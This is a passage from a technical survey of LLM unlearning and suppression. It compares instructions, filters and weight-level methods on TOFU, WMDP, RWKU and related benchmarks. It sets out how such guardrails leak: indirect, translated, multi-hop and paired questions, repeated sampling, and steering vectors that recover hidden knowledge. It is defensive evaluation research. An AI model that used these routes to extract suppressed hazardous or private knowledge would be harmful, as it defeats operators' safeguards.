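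The clean helper has the opposite problem, because it must really lack the knowledge. Suriyakumar and colleagues left out the Harry Potter part of MUSE because they had no version of Llama-2 that had never seen the books and would have had to train one from scratch. On the news articles, they tried substituting an unlearned model, which lowered the score on retained material from 34 to 28, although a variant that only lowers probabilities did better.

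The gap between small and large models should matter most for a hazardous topic, because the large model may have learned it from thousands of documents besides the operator's samples, and may combine facts in ways that a 1B model can't. The helpers would then produce an offset for the samples but almost none for the rest of what the large model knows about the topic. The papers that introduced δ-unlearning, ULD, UCD and Merchant and Levy's method include no results on WMDP, so it is still unclear whether small helpers can suppress a large model's expertise.

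## How instructed forgetting leaks: indirect, multilingual and multi-step questions

Most of the benchmark questions discussed so far name a person or a topic and ask for a fact about it in English. But people often describe someone whose name they can't remember, write in another language, or ask a question that relies on the fact without asking for it. Instructions and filters that work well on direct questions can miss all of these.

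### Five questions about one author

Suppose an operator wants a model to forget Carmen Montenegro, the invented author of historical fiction. For this example, suppose the model also learned that she wrote a novel called *The Lantern Tax*, won the Vela Prize in 2019 and was born in Chile. The operator can choose among three guardrails:

- an instruction to answer as if the model had never heard of her;
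- an input filter, here a small classifier trained on direct English questions about her;
- an output filter, here a language model that reads each draft answer without the question and checks whether it reveals anything about her.

The table shows which guardrail should catch each question. The entries come from reasoning about how the methods work. They are not measurements.

| Question | Answer that uses the knowledge | Instruction | Input filter | Output filter |
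|---|---|---|---|---|
| What genre does Carmen Montenegro write in? | "Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who wrote *The Lantern Tax*, and what kind of books does she write? | "Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction." | Probably | No | Yes |
| What genre does Carmen Montenegro write in? (asked in Russian) | The same answer in Russian | Probably | Unlikely | Probably |
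| In which country was the winner of the 2019 Vela Prize born? | "Chile." | Uncertain | No | No |
| My book club wants a change from crime novels. Would *The Lantern Tax* do? | "Yes." | Unlikely | No | No |

An instruction doesn't change the weights, so the model still connects *The Lantern Tax* to Montenegro and to historical fiction. To obey, it also has to recognize that the instruction applies to the question. That should be easiest when Montenegro's name is about to appear in the answer. Takashiro and colleagues saw their trained model work out "Paris" and then replace it with "forgot" in the last layer. The answer about the prize winner's birthplace never contains Montenegro's name, so the model can get from the prize to Chile without writing anything the instruction forbids. In the book club question, the knowledge only makes "Yes" more likely, whereas a model with no knowledge of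 her would say it didn't know the novel, or guess.

The input filter learned from its training examples which wordings go with Montenegro. To recognize the question about the Vela Prize, it would also have to encode the fact that she won it. The operator can add titles and prizes to the examples, but a filter that catches every indirect question about her would need most of the knowledge that the operator wants to suppress. That may be practical for one author with twenty known facts, but it is much harder for a weapons topic, where nobody has a full list of the facts and a small classifier could not store them all.

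Rewording the question does not affect the output filter, and neither does translating it into Russian if the filter's language model can process Russian. The filter fails when the answer, such as "Chile", is too short to reveal anything by itself. Anthropic's newer classifiers check the question together with the answer, but that would help here only if the classifier could identify who had won the prize.

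### Answers that depend on a forgotten fact

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* compares direct questions with questions that only depend on the forgotten material. The researchers told DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o to answer as if their knowledge ended at a chosen date, then asked three sets of questions:

- 675 questions about facts that changed after the date, such as who is president of the United States;
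- 303 questions about words whose meaning changed, such as "TikTok", which in 2010 meant the sound of a clock;
- 689 questions about facts that changed because of some later event that the question does not mention. A model with a cutoff of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics take place in 2020, because it can't know that a pandemic will delay them until 2021.

The instruction worked on about 82.5% of the factual questions and 70.0% of the word meanings, but on only 19.2% of the questions that depend on a later event. The figure for word meanings is probably too high, because a definition counted as a success if it was closer to the old meaning than the model's usual definition was, even if it was still closer to the new meaning.

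Models trained to reason did much better on the questions that depend on a later event. With the study's two prompts, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72% and 70% of these questions, and OpenAI's o3 on 48% and 53%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o succeeded on between 13% and 20%. The four models' scores were much closer on the factual questions.

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* tries to improve the instruction by having the model write two sentences before answering, one stating its cutoff and one recalling relevant facts with their years. The table shows the share of dependent questions on which each model chose the answer that fits the cutoff, given the plain instruction, the instruction plus "Let's think step by step", or the instruction plus both sentences.

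| Model | Instruction only | Step-by-step reasoning | Both recall sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Even the best prompt failed on more than a quarter of the questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate, and the researchers suspect that long reasoning leads the model to recall events from after the cutoff.

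The two studies give different estimates of how bad the problem is. Both report a looser measure that counts any changed answer as a success. By that measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 14.4% of the dependent questions in the first study and 56.7% in the second, with the same prompt. Part of the difference may arise because the second study kept only questions that every tested model answered correctly without the instruction, which removed cases where the model had nothing to change. The 19.2% average is therefore probably too pessimistic.

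Instructed forgetting also leaks on direct questions. The later study asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 historical events, from the 13th century to the 21st, had happened. The model could date all of them, and the instruction set its knowledge cutoff zero to nine years before each event. It correctly denied the event 72.0% of the time on average with the plain instruction, and 89.5% with both recall sentences. The plain instruction worked worst when the cutoff was the year of the event (67.3%) and best when it was nine years earlier (74.9%).

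Forecasting is a stricter test, because every forecast can depend on something the model should not know. When Li and colleagues gave nine models a cutoff instruction, the models kept about half of their advantage on events they could have seen. A comparison with human forecasters makes it harder to attribute that advantage to easier questions. Forecasters on Metaculus, scored on their predictions from the first two weeks of each question, did about equally well on events the models could have seen and events they could not, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. The models scored 0.11 and 0.24. The 0.11 probably comes from models without the instruction, since the gaps reported with the instruction are smaller, between 0.064 and 0.097. Those gaps are still roughly six to nine times the human gap.

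Li and colleagues also tracked scores over time and found that GPT-5.1's score got worse by about 0.13 at its training cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff around January 2025. If harder questions had caused this, both models' scores would have got worse in the same months.

A rough calculation shows how little each forecast has to change. Suppose the model's knowledge of the outcome $y$ moves its forecast a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the honest value $p$ toward $y$. The distance between forecast and outcome shrinks by a factor of $1-\lambda$, so the Brier score becomes

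$$(1-\lambda)^2(p-y)^2.$$

With the instruction, the nine models' gap averages about 0.07. If their honest score would have been 0.24, they scored about 0.17, which gives $(1-\lambda)^2\approx0.71$ and $\lambda\approx0.16$. For an event that then happened, an honest forecast of 40% would rise to about 50%. A reader could not tell from that forecast, or from the reasoning behind it, that the model knew the outcome.

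Leakage is easier to identify in some answers than in others. Gemini 2.5 Flash was certain that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and it cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that it was supposed not to know about. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% probability to a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, reasoning that such ceasefires are historically rare. Li and colleagues treat this as a likely rationalization of a known outcome, but a well-informed forecaster in January 2023 could have said the same, so a single case like this can't show a leak.

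Reasoning models leaked more in the forecasting test, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that they obey a cutoff better. A possible explanation is that a question about the Olympics has a definite answer for someone who never heard of the pandemic, and a reasoning model can work it out from the four-year cycle. A forecasting question has no such answer. The tests also measure different things, since the earlier one counts a changed answer as success and the forecasting one counts any trace of the outcome as failure.

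None of these three studies tested a weight-level method on the same questions, so they can't show whether unlearning would leak less. Unlearning everything after a given date would also be difficult, because the developer would have to find every document that reflects later events.

### Answers reached through a second fact

The question about the prize winner's birthplace is a multi-hop question, meaning that answering it takes two or more facts in sequence. Weight-level methods often fail on these. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which Elon Musk asks a developer to remove his data. After unlearning, the model should be unable to say who runs Tesla or where Tesla's chief executive was born.

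They took linked facts from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing edits to a model's knowledge, and removed single facts with weight-level methods. With each method, they also trained on facts to retain, because the models collapsed otherwise. They then asked 1,036 questions that depend on a removed fact, most of them with two steps. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model ranked the correct answer first when 5% of the facts were to be forgotten. Where a column has no figure, the method does not apply to single facts or was left out of the comparison.

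| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, removed facts | Llama-3.1-8B, multi-hop, forget | Llama-3.1-8B, multi-hop, retain | Phi-3.5-Mini, removed facts | Phi-3.5-Mini, multi-hop, forget | Phi-3.5-Mini, multi-hop, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 66.8 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 34.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 |
| Negative preference optimization | 66.8 | 90.0 | 95.4 | 36.6 | 88.5 | 90.2 |
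| Splitting and lookup (no change to weights) | – | 17.5 | 84.8 | – | 16.7 | 81.9 |
| Splitting with gradient ascent | – | 6.8 | 80.5 | – | 10.1 | 73.2 |
| Splitting with negative preference optimization | – | 7.4 | 86.2 | – | 10.8 | 76.8 |

The problem is clearest in Phi-3.5. Gradient ascent cut its accuracy on the facts to be removed from 89.1% to 34.9%, but its accuracy on questions that depend on those facts hardly changed. After negative preference optimization, accuracy on the dependent questions rose, probably because training on the retained facts also helped the model answer longer questions. The methods were weak on Llama, where two thirds of the facts they were meant to remove were still the model's first choice.

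The method from Choi and colleagues, MUNCH, splits the question so that the system can check each fact separately:

1. GPT-4o turns the question about Tesla into "Who is the CEO of Tesla?" and a follow-up about that person's birthplace.
2. The original model, which still has all its knowledge, answers each part in order.
3. The unlearned model scores each answer by its negative log-probability. An answer it gives a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1, and one it gives 0.001 scores about 6.9.
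4. If any score exceeds a threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise it returns the last answer.

The system can skip the scoring when a part closely matches a stored list of forgotten facts. The unlearned model never writes anything the user sees, so this is suppression with an unlearned model as the gate. Splitting also works without an unlearned model. In the row marked "splitting and lookup", GPT-4o split the question and answered the parts, and the system refused when an answer matched a stored fact. The leak rate on Llama was 17.5%, compared with about 90% for the weight-level methods.

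Splitting the question reduced accuracy on retained multi-hop questions, which the system should still answer, by 9 to 13 points compared with unlearning alone. It also adds several model calls to every question. GPT-4o wrote the answers in the lookup version, so we can learn little from it about Llama or Phi. Choi and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a model that was only instructed to forget, so we can't tell how one would do on the same questions.

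The leakage figures may also be too high. They measure which answer the model ranks first, but when Llama wrote its own replies to the multi-hop questions, those replies shared only 29% of their words with the correct answers even before treatment. Some answers are also easy to reach without the forgotten fact. When asked which continent Castres Olympique's home country is in, the original model wrongly placed the French sports team in the United Kingdom but still answered "Europe". A model that had never learned where the team plays could easily guess the same. Choi and colleagues do not settle how many steps forgetting should reach, because almost all facts are eventually connected. Thaker and colleagues found that unlearning methods also fail when a question combines something to forget with something to keep.

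### Descriptions, reversed questions and gaps to fill

RWKU, the benchmark of 200 famous people, compares an instruction with weight-level methods on the same questions. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, told a model to behave as if it had forgotten one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. They call the method in-context unlearning, but it relies on an instruction and uses no relabeled examples. The test has three parts:

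- 3,268 sentences from Wikipedia with a gap to fill;
- 2,879 direct questions;
- 6,984 harder questions, which include descriptions that ask for the person's name, aliases in place of names, translations into French, German and Spanish, and prompts designed to overcome a refusal.

The table shows the share of the correct answer's words that each model reproduced. "Neighboring" covers related facts that the model should keep. For example, if the model has to forget Stephen King, it should no longer say who wrote *The Shining* but should still name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

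| Model | Method | Gaps | Direct | Harder | Neighboring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Untreated | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Instruction | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Negative preference optimization | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Training to refuse | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Untreated | 47.1 | 47.4 | 55.8 | 58.3 |
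| Phi-3-Mini | Instruction | 45.2 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 54.0 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Gradient ascent | 17.8 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 50.2 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Negative preference optimization | 22.5 | 16.9 | 27.3 | 51.3 |

On Llama 3, the instruction to forget leaked less than every weight-level method on all three kinds of question. It still leaked five times as much on the harder questions as on direct ones. It leaked even more on gap-filling questions, perhaps because they look like text exercises and the model is less likely to connect them to the instruction. Training the model to refuse had the same weakness to a greater degree. It lowered the score on direct questions from 76.4 to 13.4 but left the gap-filling score at 72.7.

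On Phi-3, the instruction leaked more than gradient ascent and negative preference optimization on every kind of question, and it hardly affected answers to fill-in-the-blank questions. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to how well they follow instructions. Whether an instruction works better than weight-level unlearning on indirect questions therefore depends on the model, as it did on WMDP.

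The instruction also made Llama 3 withhold much more than it should. Its score on neighboring facts fell by 35 points, compared with 12 for gradient ascent and 18 for negative preference optimization. This suggests that the model partly avoids the whole subject, which would also help it withhold answers to indirect questions. Jin and colleagues tested another inference-time method, a fixed vector that steers the model's activations, and it did worse on both counts. Its leakage over all forget questions was 34.8%, compared with 12.8% for the instruction, and its score on neighboring facts fell to 42.6.

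Jin and colleagues report that multiple-choice questions and reversed questions, which describe the person and ask for the name, were among the most effective at recovering knowledge. They do not list translated questions among the most effective.

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting with Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuned Harry Potter model. One prompt told Llama-2-7B that it knew absolutely nothing about the books and should answer related questions incorrectly. An alternative prompt asked it to respond randomly because the user was hiding the knowledge from copyright lawyers. On a familiarity test in which the models completed passages, fine-tuning lowered Llama-2's score by 77%, and prompting lowered it by less. Unlearning from the weights therefore leaked less on this test. Thaker and colleagues found the same with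 their own prefix on the same base model.

The fine-tuned model's advantage disappeared on 1,239 trivia questions about the books, which Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 write. It did slightly better than the untreated Llama-2 on short-answer questions and only a little worse on questions with two options. Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model to avoid words from the Harry Potter world, and a reply of "A" or "B" contains none of them. The model's knowledge still determined which letter it chose, as it would determine the "Yes" in the book club example. Knowledge can therefore leak through such answers after weight-level unlearning, as it can after an instruction to forget. Lynch and colleagues tried their instructions only on the familiarity test, so there is no figure for how a prompted model would do on the trivia.

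### Other languages

Most evidence on languages concerns weight-level methods. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which researchers removed knowledge in English, then tested other languages and typically found that forgetting transferred inconsistently and to a limited extent. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) gives the example of a stereotype that a model loses in English but may still hold in Hindi.

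*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures how the number of languages used in unlearning affects the result. The researchers took nine models that knew the same facts in six languages and removed the facts using examples in one, three or all six. Lower is better in every column.

| Languages used for unlearning | Leakage | Gibberish | Damage to retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
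| English only | 0.553 | 0.031 | 0.129 |
| Best three | 0.196 | 0.129 | 0.105 |
| All six | 0.137 | 0.169 | 0.130 |

Adding languages removed more of the knowledge but made the models produce more gibberish on the forget questions. The best three languages achieved most of the reduction and did the least damage elsewhere.

The input filter trained on English questions about Montenegro has the same problem, but an operator can probably fix it with less harm. Adding translated questions to a classifier's training data doesn't change the guarded model, so it can't make that model produce gibberish. Anthropic already translates some of the synthetic data it uses to train its classifiers. An operator could also translate each incoming question into English before the filter reads it, which would require another model call. Neither step would help with a question that describes Montenegro without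 naming her.

*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) finds that the effect of unlearning in one language on a second language is a poor predictor of the effect in the opposite direction. A low score in the second language on the knowledge to be forgotten may reflect damage to the model. In one setting, after negative preference optimization with Arabic data, the model scored 0.596 in Arabic on the knowledge it was meant to keep, but averaged only 0.030 in the other languages. It had lost nearly everything in those languages, including what it was supposed to forget.

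*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) found little leakage when it applied four weight-level methods to TOFU's 1% forget set and then asked the questions in other languages. Only 2.95% of the answers shared more than 30% of their words with the correct ones, and most of those were in German or Spanish. But deliberate attacks in English extracted forgotten material from models treated with the same methods 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, so ordinary questions are a poor test of how well a system resists attack.

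No answer in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese crossed the 30% threshold, which may be partly due to the scoring. ROUGE-L counts shared words, and a widely used implementation discards every character outside the basic Latin alphabet. If the test used that version, any answer in those three scripts would have scored close to zero, whatever it revealed. When Lynch and colleagues translated the Harry Potter passages into Spanish and Russian, the fine-tuned model still scored below the untreated Llama-2, but the untreated model did so badly in both languages that there was little knowledge to detect.

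Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) extended TOFU to five languages in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* and found that forgetting transferred best between languages that share a script and a family. Unlearning left the early layers, which represent meaning in a form that the languages share, largely unchanged. It acted mainly in the later layers, which turn that meaning into words. They conclude that the weight-level methods hid the knowledge without erasing it. By adding a single steering direction to the activations while the model ran, they recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model.

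## What it shows that filters and prompts do well on unlearning benchmarks

A filter that searches for two authors' names makes a TOFU model decline every question about them, and adding noise when a gate flags a prompt lowers accuracy on WMDP to chance. Neither method changes the weights. These results also matter for weight-level unlearning, because researchers cite the same kinds of scores as evidence that it works.

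The argument against reading the scores that way has four steps:

1. Whether a developer has removed knowledge from a model is a fact about its weights.
2. Forget and retain questions measure only the model's outputs.
3. Some prompts, filters and gates score as well on these questions as weight-level methods do, while the weights still hold the knowledge.
4. A high score is therefore compatible with removal and with its absence, so it can't show by itself that removal took place.

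The third step holds only for some methods. The one-line instruction left WMDP biology accuracy at 48.7%, far above RMU's 31.2%. But one good case per benchmark is enough for the argument. Name search does well on TOFU, ECO does well on WMDP, and on RWKU, Llama 3 leaked less with a plain instruction than with any weight-level method.

How little a pass proves depends on how often methods pass without removing anything. Let $r$ be the share of proposed methods that truly remove knowledge, $s$ the chance that such a method passes the benchmark, and $f$ the chance that any other method passes. The probability that a method that passed has removed the knowledge is

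$$\frac{rs}{rs+(1-r)f}.$$

Suppose that $r$ is 20% and $s$ is 90%. If $f$, the share of methods that pass without removing the knowledge, is 5%, then a method that passes has an 82% chance of having removed it. If $f$ is 60%, the chance is 27%, only slightly above the initial 20%. The good results of filters and prompts are evidence that $f$ is high.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but it can still work like a filter by teaching the model to recognize forget questions and answer them badly. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that compared a model's internal representations of TOFU-style questions it had been trained to forget, trained to keep, or never seen. After unlearning, the kept and never-seen questions still lay close together, while the forgotten ones had moved far from both. If the training had left no trace, the forgotten questions should have looked like the never-seen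 ones. Better forgetting scores also tended to go with wider separation. Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent and its variants make the model treat a forget question as a signal to act ignorant, much as suppression does.

A high score shows that the system, with its guardrails running, withheld the answers from someone who asked in the benchmark's format and did not try to get around the guardrails. A low score is more conclusive, because a model that still answers the forget questions has not lost the knowledge, unless a model retrained without the forget data could answer them too.

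A single answer that omits a forgotten fact is limited evidence that the fact is hidden, even from ordinary users. Ren and colleagues point out that most tests record only the model's most likely reply, even though the correct answer may also have a substantial probability. If the fact appears in 5% of replies, a user who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Forget questions that are easy to recognize

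Nearly every TOFU question concerns one author, whose full name appears in the question or the answer. The name search in the original guardrail experiments checked only the answers and missed 8% of the forget questions in the largest set. For their position paper, Thaker and colleagues searched the questions as well. This caught every question in the forget sets covering two and ten authors, and 99.7% of those in the set covering twenty. The one question it missed contained only the author's last name.

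The search made no mistakes on the retained authors. It could not make any on TOFU's questions about real authors and world facts, because those questions never mention the invented authors. The search uses no information about what any author wrote, so its score reflects how the benchmark sorts its questions. Some questions about a real person who asked a company to forget her would identify her only by her job, her town or part of her name.

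The name search also makes the denominator of TOFU's truth ratio zero, so the ratio is undefined, although a badly designed filter should get a bad score. Thaker and colleagues suggest asking the model to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, which could reveal whether it still prefers the correct one. They also recommend testing any new metric on a simple filter before relying on it.

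Refusals fail TOFU's statistical test when it produces a number. Turani and colleagues put a refusal instruction behind GUARD-IT's gate and got a p-value of 0.003 on the 1% set and about $6\times10^{-14}$ on the 5% set, both below the 0.05 threshold. GUARD-IT reached 0.77 on the 1% set with the same 1B model. The test therefore distinguishes a refusal from an uninformed guess, which accuracy does not. But a pass doesn't show that the knowledge was removed either, because the test only compares two sets of outputs and GUARD-IT leaves the weights intact.

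On WMDP, the forget questions are at expert level and most of the retain questions are general exam questions. A small model can therefore separate many of them by difficulty when prompted to judge whether each question suits a college exam.

Thaker and colleagues then trained a classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and a conversation quality score out of ten.

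| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | Full MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Classifier, all questions | 32.8 | 40.5 | 38.2 | 55.7 | 6.45 |
| Classifier, unseen half | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 54.1 | 6.45 |

The classifier nearly matched RMU on biology and did better on chemistry, but it suppressed much less in cybersecurity. The scores on the unseen half of the questions were close to the scores on all questions, so it had not simply memorized its training examples. It did need training on questions in the benchmark's own format. When the researchers trained it instead on WMDP's official forget material, a set of scraped articles, it did no better than chance on the exam questions.

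### Scores below chance

A score slightly below the 25% expected from guessing may be due to chance. On 1,000 questions, random guessing will score between about 22% and 28% in 95% of tests. DeepSeek-V2's 23.2% on biology with ECO is within that range.

Scores well below the range need another explanation. The model may no longer reply in the required format. For example, the soft prompt that cut accuracy on WMDP biology to 5.4% was trained to make the model say words such as "unknown" in place of an answer letter. Alternatively, the model may still be able to identify the correct option but avoid choosing it.

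A system that always avoids the right answer can reveal it. Suppose it gives a random wrong option to every flagged question, as the second step of the two-step WMDP filter is meant to do. A single reply looks like a guess, but someone who asks the same question ten times will see all three wrong options about 95% of the time, and the option that never appears is the right one. A system that chose among all four options at random would score higher on the test and reveal nothing. Lowering the score on forget questions is therefore an improvement only until it reaches the score of a model that lacks the knowledge. Papers that report "lower is better" without that reference point can give the top rank to a method that leaks answers.

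### Small changes to the questions

The position paper by Thaker and colleagues is the most direct test of how much benchmark scores depend on the exact questions. Of the 72 papers it surveys, all from one public collection, 82% rely on forget and retain questions. Almost half use one of five benchmarks: TOFU, WMDP, Who's Harry Potter, a set of extractable training passages, and the safety-related questions in PKU-SafeRLHF. Papers that used these five received over 80% of the citations in the collection. The researchers acknowledge that the collection may reflect its curator's choices.

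They then assumed the mildest user they could justify, someone who asks coherent English questions on the benchmark's subject. They ruled out prompts found by an optimizer, random strings of characters, translations and access to the weights, so a method that fails this test has failed without being attacked.

Each new prompt contained two ordinary TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. In one example, the first question asks for the name of an author born in Astana in 1952, and the second asks for the name of one born in Accra in 1953. A model retrained without the first author invented an answer about him and correctly named the second, Adwoa Ampomah. The model treated with preference optimization refused the whole prompt. ECO's gate did not flag the prompt, so the model correctly named both authors, including the one it should have forgotten.

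On the full test, with twenty authors to forget, preference optimization and ECO both answered retain questions well when they were asked alone and much worse when they were asked in a pair. The outputs suggest that the two methods usually treated the whole pair as a forget question. Gradient ascent scored about the same in both conditions, though it scored lower than the other two on the standard test, where retain questions are asked alone.

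The split doesn't depend on whether a method changes the weights, since preference optimization fine-tunes the model and ECO doesn't. Both treat a prompt as a single unit that is either forbidden or allowed. The name search would do the same, so it would withhold the whole answer, including the half that should be retained, unless the operator first divided the prompt into separate questions.

**WMDP.** The researchers took MMLU questions that the model should still answer and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the unlearning data. This should make the questions slightly easier, since the new option is absurd in, for example, a question about the branches of government. Zephyr-7B without unlearning did generally score higher. After unlearning with RMU, the model's accuracy fell by nearly 30 points in college biology and by 28 points over all of MMLU,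 which left it close to chance. A version with extra adversarial training, meant to make RMU harder to break, scored below chance in every category.

*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark built around such overlaps, found that this last weakness is largely specific to RMU. Adding forget-related terms to multiple-choice questions for three other datasets barely changed the scores of the weight-level methods it tested.

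*BLUR* also repeated the paired-question test on TOFU. A model treated with gradient ascent reproduced 32% of the words in retained answers when the question came alone and 31% when it came in a pair, which agrees with the position paper. Perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, was about 1.1 for the untreated model. For the treated model it rose to 128 on forget questions and 163 on retain questions, but only to 3.7 on pairs. The damage seems tied to the single-question format, the only one the model saw during unlearning. This is only one treated model, and the paper's account of the mechanism may differ, but the result is hard to reconcile with the removal of particular facts.

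Real questions often involve both harmless and hazardous subjects. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the example of Botox as a treatment for migraine, which is ordinary medicine but also concerns a toxin that WMDP treats as a potential weapon.

### Methods fitted to the test

Filters and gates are particularly hard to benchmark because their designers need to know what forbidden questions look like. If a benchmark provides no separate practice questions, the designers will look at the test questions.

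The clearest case is ECO's first WMDP gate, which sorted questions by the line that names their subject. The retained subjects usually had "college" in their names and the WMDP subjects did not. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the line, the gate was right 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. Liu and colleagues later trained a gate without the line, and it missed only 0.9% of the questions, so the criticism discredited the original score but not the method.

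Benchmark scores can also overstate how well weight-level methods unlearn. The position paper cites two whose success was reported on the same PKU-SafeRLHF questions used to train them, although that benchmark provides separate test data. Ren and colleagues identify a further weakness in fine-tuned benchmarks such as TOFU. A model that has only just learned some facts may lose them during any further training, so part of a method's forgetting score may have nothing to do with the method's design.

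Even a careful benchmark designer can't always tell what a model should still know after unlearning. RMU cut accuracy on the MMLU virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, and WMDP counts that as damage because virology is in the retain set. But a model that had lost dangerous knowledge about viruses might well do worse on a virology exam. RWKU has the same problem with its questions on neighboring facts. Measuring how much of the loss is correct would require comparison with a model retrained without the target data.

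### Replies to the criticism

The benchmarks' developers had already warned against reading too much into them. WMDP's developers wrote that testing on it alone could give "a false sense of model safety". Eldan and Russinovich thought their Harry Potter test might miss cleverer ways of extracting the knowledge, and TOFU's developers said it left out some scenarios. Thaker and colleagues quote all three warnings but say most papers still cite the benchmarks as measures of success. Four papers in their review tested unlearning only on WMDP. They also find the warnings too vague to help, because all three leave out what a good score does establish.

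Another reply is that filters remove nothing from the model, but that this doesn't matter. In their guardrail paper, Thaker and colleagues argue that a company that has released a model's weights can never withdraw the data from those copies. Deleting someone's data is then only meaningful for models whose weights the company has kept private, and users of those models see only outputs. These users also have no retrained model to compare with, so a filter that fails TOFU's statistical test may still protect the person who asked for the deletion. Ren and colleagues similarly think that companies can prefer suppression where it meets their practical needs.

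On this view, a filter's high score is a success and only the name "unlearning" is wrong. The position paper proposes reserving "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training examples and calling the blocking of a topic "censorship" or "alignment". Triantafillou and colleagues propose almost the opposite, reserving "unlearning" for topics. Both groups want the two problems kept apart, but they use the word differently, so a reader has to check which problem a paper means.

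The reply is persuasive about what a hosted service needs, but it does not answer the validity argument. If only outputs matter, changing the weights does not count in favor of a weight-level method that scores the same as a name search, and the method's compute and side effects still need to be justified.

Another response is to change the measurement. The guardrail paper defends filters but also asks for metrics that examine the weights directly, because researchers who believe in fine-tuning otherwise have no way to show its advantage. The usual proposal is to test whether someone with the weights can recover the knowledge. Such tests can produce false alarms, because the attack itself can supply the knowledge it appears to uncover. Ren and colleagues describe work on attacks that optimize the model's input embeddings and can make it output almost any text, including facts it never learned.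 These tests therefore need to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge, as a control.

### Evaluation since 2025

The position paper recommends testing on question formats that developers have not seen, specifying exactly which data the model should forget, and stating what kind of user the method must withstand, including whether that user can obtain the weights, how many questions they may ask, whether they see scores or only text, and whether they still have an older copy of the model. The paper also encourages more work on methods with provable guarantees, which so far work mainly for small models or for data added in fine-tuning. Later evaluations have adopted some of these recommendations.

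Fan and colleagues tested twelve weight-level methods on WMDP with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and added questions that require a written answer. Their entailment score is the share of replies from which a separate model can infer the correct answer, so a lower score means more forgetting. The untreated model scored 0.70, ELM 0.38, preference optimization 0.24, RMU 0.16 and negative preference optimization 0.02.

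The last figure is less impressive than it looks. Models treated with RMU and with negative preference optimization gave the same wrong letter to one question about viruses, so the standard test would mark them identically. When asked to write the answer, the model treated with negative preference optimization repeated a meaningless string. It scored about as well as the RMU model overall on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but it had lost much more of its ability to follow instructions and solve arithmetic problems. When Fan and colleagues combined forgetting with general ability in both formats, RMU had the best balance of the twelve.

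Preference optimization also moved up the rankings. It had scored poorly on multiple choice, where a refusal can't count as an answer, but on written answers it kept the model's abilities close to those of the untreated model. The study tested neither prompts nor filters, so it can't show whether the top-ranked methods beat a simple version of either.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ranks RMU lower, placing it with several other methods in a "no-op class", after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. The label suggests that these methods changed little on the paper's measures, which would fit a model that has learned to give wrong letters on multiple-choice questions but has lost little else.

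The TOFU comparison by Turani and colleagues tested weight-level and inference-time methods under one protocol, which changed the ranking of the inference-time methods. In-context unlearning, a retrieval method that adds confidentiality instructions to the prompt, and ECO all scored close to the untreated model on the memorization measure. The refusal instruction behind GUARD-IT's gate scored 0.13 on the 1% set with the 1B model, against 0.68 for GUARD-IT. These methods change the prompt or its embeddings, while the measure depends largely on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. GUARD-IT changes the activations that determine this probability.

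The simple methods that did well in 2024 do badly on these newer measures, but a more elaborate form of suppression does well. GUARD-IT slightly outperformed RMU on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, lowering Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 26.5% with MMLU at 58.1%, compared with 28.2% and 57.5% for RMU. The newer measures are harder to do well on, but they still don't distinguish suppressing knowledge from removing it.

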